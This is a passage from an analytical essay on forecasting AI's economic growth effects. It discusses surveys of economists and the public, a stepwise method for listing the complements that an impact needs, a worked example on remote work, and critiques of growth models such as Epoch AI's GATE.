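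| | Economists | AI experts | Skilled forecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–49, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The economists expected AI to improve a great deal but growth to stay close to its 2.4% average of the previous five years. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, they forecast growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The economists' most common explanation was that adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was for electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned the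 years needed to build power plants and data centres, and an ageing population.

Karger and colleagues then worked out where the spread in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 came from.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI ability | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
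| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

By this measure, an economist who knew in advance how capable AI would be in 2030 would remove only about 5% of the spread. The economists disagreed with one another almost entirely about AI's effects.

Cunningham (2025) compared 14 published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and reached the opposite conclusion, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). The forecasts range from Acemoglu's 0.07 extra percentage points of growth a year to about 30.

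The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the survey's method relies on respondents' own beliefs about how much AI's abilities matter. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers. If both think rapid progress would raise growth from 2.5% to 3.3%, their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.1 percentage points. If both think it would raise growth to 20%, the forecasts differ by more than two points. Disagreement about AI's abilities matters much more among people who expect able AI to have enormous effects, and several of the published forecasts come from such people.

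The survey has other weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts approached completed it. The forms displayed past growth prominently, which may have drawn answers towards it. Each level also combined office work with robotics, so two people who assumed rapid progress might have had different machines in mind. Karger and colleagues judge from the written explanations that this last problem was small. The survey is still good evidence that most economists would not change their growth forecasts much if they learned that AI was about to become far more capable.

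### The steps

A forecaster can keep ability and effect apart by working in this order.

1. Name the impact, with a place, a date and an amount. "AI transforms medicine" is too vague for anyone to list its complements, but "AI adds a year to American life expectancy by 2045" is not. The choice also affects what the forecast is worth. Conversable Economist, discussing Jones's work, suggests that gains in health could matter more to people than gains in GDP.
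2. List what the impact needs, working backwards from the impact to the AI. Someone who starts from the AI may stop at a finished product and forget the surgeons and operating theatres.
3. Strike out anything that people could do another way.
4. Give each remaining complement a range of dates, and note which ones depend on the same thing, such as investors' money. The full impact has to wait for the last complement, so the most uncertain ones deserve the most attention.
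5. Estimate how much people gain while some complements are missing.
6. Add the time that firms need to reorganise. At least part of this wait comes after the others.
7. Shorten the waits that AI could shorten, but only the part of each wait that consists of thinking. If an expert's date already assumes help from AI, shortening it again counts that help twice.
8. Write down in advance which observations would change the forecast, and by how much.

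### The list depends on the impact

The second step gives very different results for different impacts.

| Impact | What it needs besides a capable model |
|---|---|
| A proof that mathematicians accept | A formal statement of the theorem, a proof checker |
| A large program in a new language | Thorough tests, an engineer who knows the code |
| A new drug in pharmacies | Laboratories, trials, a regulator's approval, factories |
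| Much higher GDP | Computing and power, redesigned firms, legal permission, new jobs for displaced workers, more of the work that AI cannot do |
| A successful attack on a bank | A weakness in one system, and an attacker |

Mathematicians could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, while the investigator in charge of the trial of the drug rentosertib expects approval to take years. The speed of one doesn't predict the speed of the other, and GDP responds even more slowly because it adds up the whole economy. Someone who expected GDP to grow because AI was proving new theorems every month would be ignoring most of the complementary innovations that growth depends on.

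The last row, which concerns harm, has the shortest list apart from the proof. As Jones argues, weak links slow the benefits of AI but may hasten harm, because breaking one link can be enough. For example, suppose a benefit needs ten independent improvements, each with a 90% chance of being ready by some date. The chance that all ten are ready is 35%. Then suppose a system has ten independent parts, each with a 10% chance that AI helps someone break it by that date. The chance that someone breaks at least one is 65%.

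This comparison overstates the danger when a system has several layers of defence, because an attacker must get through all of them and so faces the same multiplication as someone seeking a benefit. Attackers also need complements. A dangerous virus requires a laboratory and someone skilled enough to work in it, although a computer attack may require very little beyond the model. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses first, if someone then installs the fixes. A forecaster should estimate when each harm will arrive from a list of the complements that harm needs. Slow GDP growth is poor evidence that a computer attack is far away, because an attack does not need hospitals, insurers and factories to reorganise.

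### An example: all the work that people could do remotely

Suppose AI does unlimited amounts of all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which makes up about a third of US GDP. How much would this add to growth?

It needs models that do nearly all of this work reliably, enough chips and power to run them, access to firms' records, rules that make AI's work valid without a person's signature, and firms that have reorganised. Robots can be left off the list because none of this work is physical. Replacing old mainframe programs can be left off too if AI tools can work with them directly. The rules stay on the list because they have no substitute.

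The median waits below, in years from now, are assumptions that only illustrate the method. The two columns allow for the complements' shared dependence on investors.

| Complement | If money stays plentiful | If money becomes scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable models | 4 | 10 |
| Chips, data centres and power | 5 | 15 |
| Access to firms' records | 5 | 10 |
| Rules that accept AI's work | 8 | 12 |

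Suppose the two columns are equally likely, and the waits within each column are independent and exponentially distributed. The chance that all four are ready is 15% within ten years and 47% within twenty. The median wait for the last one is about 21 years overall, about 15 if money stays plentiful and about 31 if it becomes scarce.

Much of the gain would come earlier if half of the remote work (a sixth of GDP) needed no professional's signature and so did not have to wait for new rules. That half would depend only on the other three complements, for which the median wait is about 16 years. By the output formula, unlimited amounts of it would raise output by 8% if σ is 0.3 and by 20% if σ is 0.5, roughly two-fifths of the gain from all the remote work.

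Firms also need time to reorganise. If they finish ten years after the last complement arrives, the median date for the full gain is about 31 years away. If AI halved the waits for reliable models, access to records and reorganisation, the median would fall by only a little more than a quarter, to between 22 and 23 years, because construction and rules would take as long as before.

Unlimited remote work multiplies output by 1.19, 1.5 or 3.4 when σ is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75. To turn this factor into extra growth per year, assume that the gain arrives at a steady rate:

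extra growth = factor^(1/years) − 1

| Years until the full gain | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 points | 4.1 points | 12.9 points |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

The date matters about as much as σ. Going from 30 years to 10 triples the extra growth, and raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 roughly triples it too. Most evidence puts σ below 0.75, and the assumed waits point to the lower two rows, so the example suggests between 0.6 and 2 extra percentage points of growth a year. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected one extra point in the late 2040s if progress was rapid.

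The top row requires all four complements and the reorganisation within ten years. If firms took five years to reorganise, the complements would have to be ready in the other five. Even if AI halved the waits for models and records, the chance of the complements being ready in time would be about 6% on these assumptions. A forecaster who thinks this is much more likely would have to disagree with numbers in the table of waits, most obviously the eight-year wait for rules.

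Most of what the growth table leaves out would raise growth. The table holds the amount of all other work fixed. If every displaced worker moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the extra growth over ten years at σ = 0.3 would be 4 points a year instead of 1.8. The table also leaves out robots, faster research, and AI that helps electricians or nurses with work it cannot do alone. Over thirty years, machines would almost certainly take over some physical work, so the bottom row is the least complete.

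Other factors left out of the forecast would lower growth. Real AI costs money to run and is limited in supply. Displaced workers may spend months or years unemployed, and firms can lose output while they reorganise. The extra growth also stops once the gain is complete, so a figure from the top row describes one decade and should not be extended to 2060. Growth would also be uneven. If half of the gain came in the middle third of the period, growth in those years would be about one and a half times the average.

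### What would change the forecast

The example gives one answer to the eighth step. News that settled whether investors would keep paying for AI would move the median date for the complements by six years in one direction or ten in the other. AI companies' revenue, compared with their spending on data centres, is therefore worth more attention than most new benchmark results. For rules, the main development to watch is whether a large country lets software sign medical reports or legal documents without a professional.

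Karger and colleagues' survey gives figures for other indicators at specific dates. The last three columns give the economists' median forecasts for 2030 at each level of AI ability.

| Indicator | Earlier reading | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% (2024) | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
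| Annual growth in output per hour | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

By August 2026, American workers were spending 5.3% of their hours using generative AI. If that figure is comparable with the one for 2024, the share has risen by about one point a year. At that rate it would reach roughly 9% by 2030, a little above the forecast for slow AI progress, even though models improved faster from 2024 to 2026 than that forecast implies. The share of hours probably reflects complements more than AI itself, which makes it useful for forecasting impact. It will become less reliable as people hand whole tasks to agents.

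Growth in output per hour is a weak signal by comparison. The forecasts for slow and rapid progress are only 1.2 points apart, and ordinary swings in the economy are often larger. In Korinek and colleagues' simulations, nearly all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, and they conclude that nobody can yet rule out any of them. They recommend measuring the inputs to those scenarios instead, including how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. The AI Frontiers article *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also recommends checking which assumptions hold in the real economy, starting with which jobs AI can automate.

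### Forecasts that leave complements implicit

Every growth forecast relies on an assumption about complements, though many forecasts never list them. Someone who extends the trend of 2% growth a year assumes that AI's complements will arrive about as fast as those of electricity and the computer did. Extending a trend in AI's test scores and expecting the economy to follow means assuming that missing complements will never hold back economic growth.

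Forecasts based on the timing of earlier technologies have the same problem, though less obviously. According to Cunningham, Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. The bank noted that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. Those two milestones may not coincide for AI. At the pace of the Census Bureau's recent surveys, half of American firms will use AI by late 2029, but the design behind today's language models will not be twenty years old until 2037. Which date is the better guide depends on what firms were doing during the twenty years before past booms. The earlier date is better if they were waiting for equipment, but if they were learning to reorganise, adoption alone will not start the boom.

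Similarly, Arnon assumed that 40 to 50% of workers would be using AI by the end of its first decade, in line with earlier technologies. Generative AI reached that range in about three years. A 2025 International Monetary Fund paper, which Cunningham also summarises, explicitly included one complement, regulation. It estimated that European rules could cut the continent's productivity gains from AI by more than 30% if they halved AI's reach in the work they cover.

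The most detailed growth model of this kind is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues. In the model, investment buys chips and better algorithms, which together determine how much useful computing AI has and therefore how many of people's tasks it can do. Automating tasks raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Epoch AI describes the results as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions and warns against treating them as its own predictions.

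The model includes some complements explicitly. Building chip factories and data centres quickly costs more than building them slowly, and users can add a scarce resource such as land. In a review, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of physical limits and bottlenecks. But a single parameter represents how scarce tasks limit output, and its default value corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. The model omits data, regulation, and the difference between office work and physical work. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* also states that the model assumes every task can be automated with enough computing and innovation.

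Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, but they call the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They then added three obstacles: workers who cannot change jobs, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and companies that capture only part of the value of their research. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

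The output formula helps explain why growth is so high. If σ is 0.6, unlimited amounts of 30% of people's tasks would multiply labour's contribution to output by about 1.7. Spread over thirty years, that gain would add less than two percentage points to annual growth, but over three years it would add about 20. Workers and equipment also adjust in GATE, so this calculation only loosely matches the model. Still, it suggests that GATE's growth is explosive largely because firms in the model start using AI for a task as soon as it can do it, without years of reorganisation.

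Potlogea and Ho argue that their results survive many of the sceptics' objections, and that anyone who gives explosive growth less than a 1% chance this century is overconfident. The second claim is reasonable. But slow adoption is not among the three obstacles they added, so their tests show little about how it would affect the model's results. They acknowledge that critics have raised both adoption and robotics. They also note that the model omits some forces that would speed up growth, above all AI's help with research outside AI development.

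The model also has far more investment in AI than we see in reality. The optimal investment in the model was $25 trillion in 2025, about thirty times what Americans now spend each year on data centres and their equipment. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors hold back, including possible regulation and uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work. Both are complements that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho suspect that investors are too cautious, but investors may also be accounting for these complements.

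Leaving complements out can also change what ordinary people seem to expect. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about parts of a forecast, including which tasks AI will manage by 2030, how much of that ability people will use, and how much time it will save. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks and people to use it for 40% of what it could do. Based on these answers, the median result from Korinek and colleagues' model was a GDP 8.6% above its path without AI, or average growth of about 3.4% a year from 2024 to 2030. Members of the public gave 2.4% when Karger and colleagues asked them directly for a growth rate.

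The surveys took place some months apart and covered slightly different years, but a gap of one point a year is large. People who answer the direct question may repeat the recent growth rate. They may also be allowing for obstacles that the model's questions leave out. A survey could separate the two explanations by asking half its respondents to list what might delay AI's effects before they give a number.
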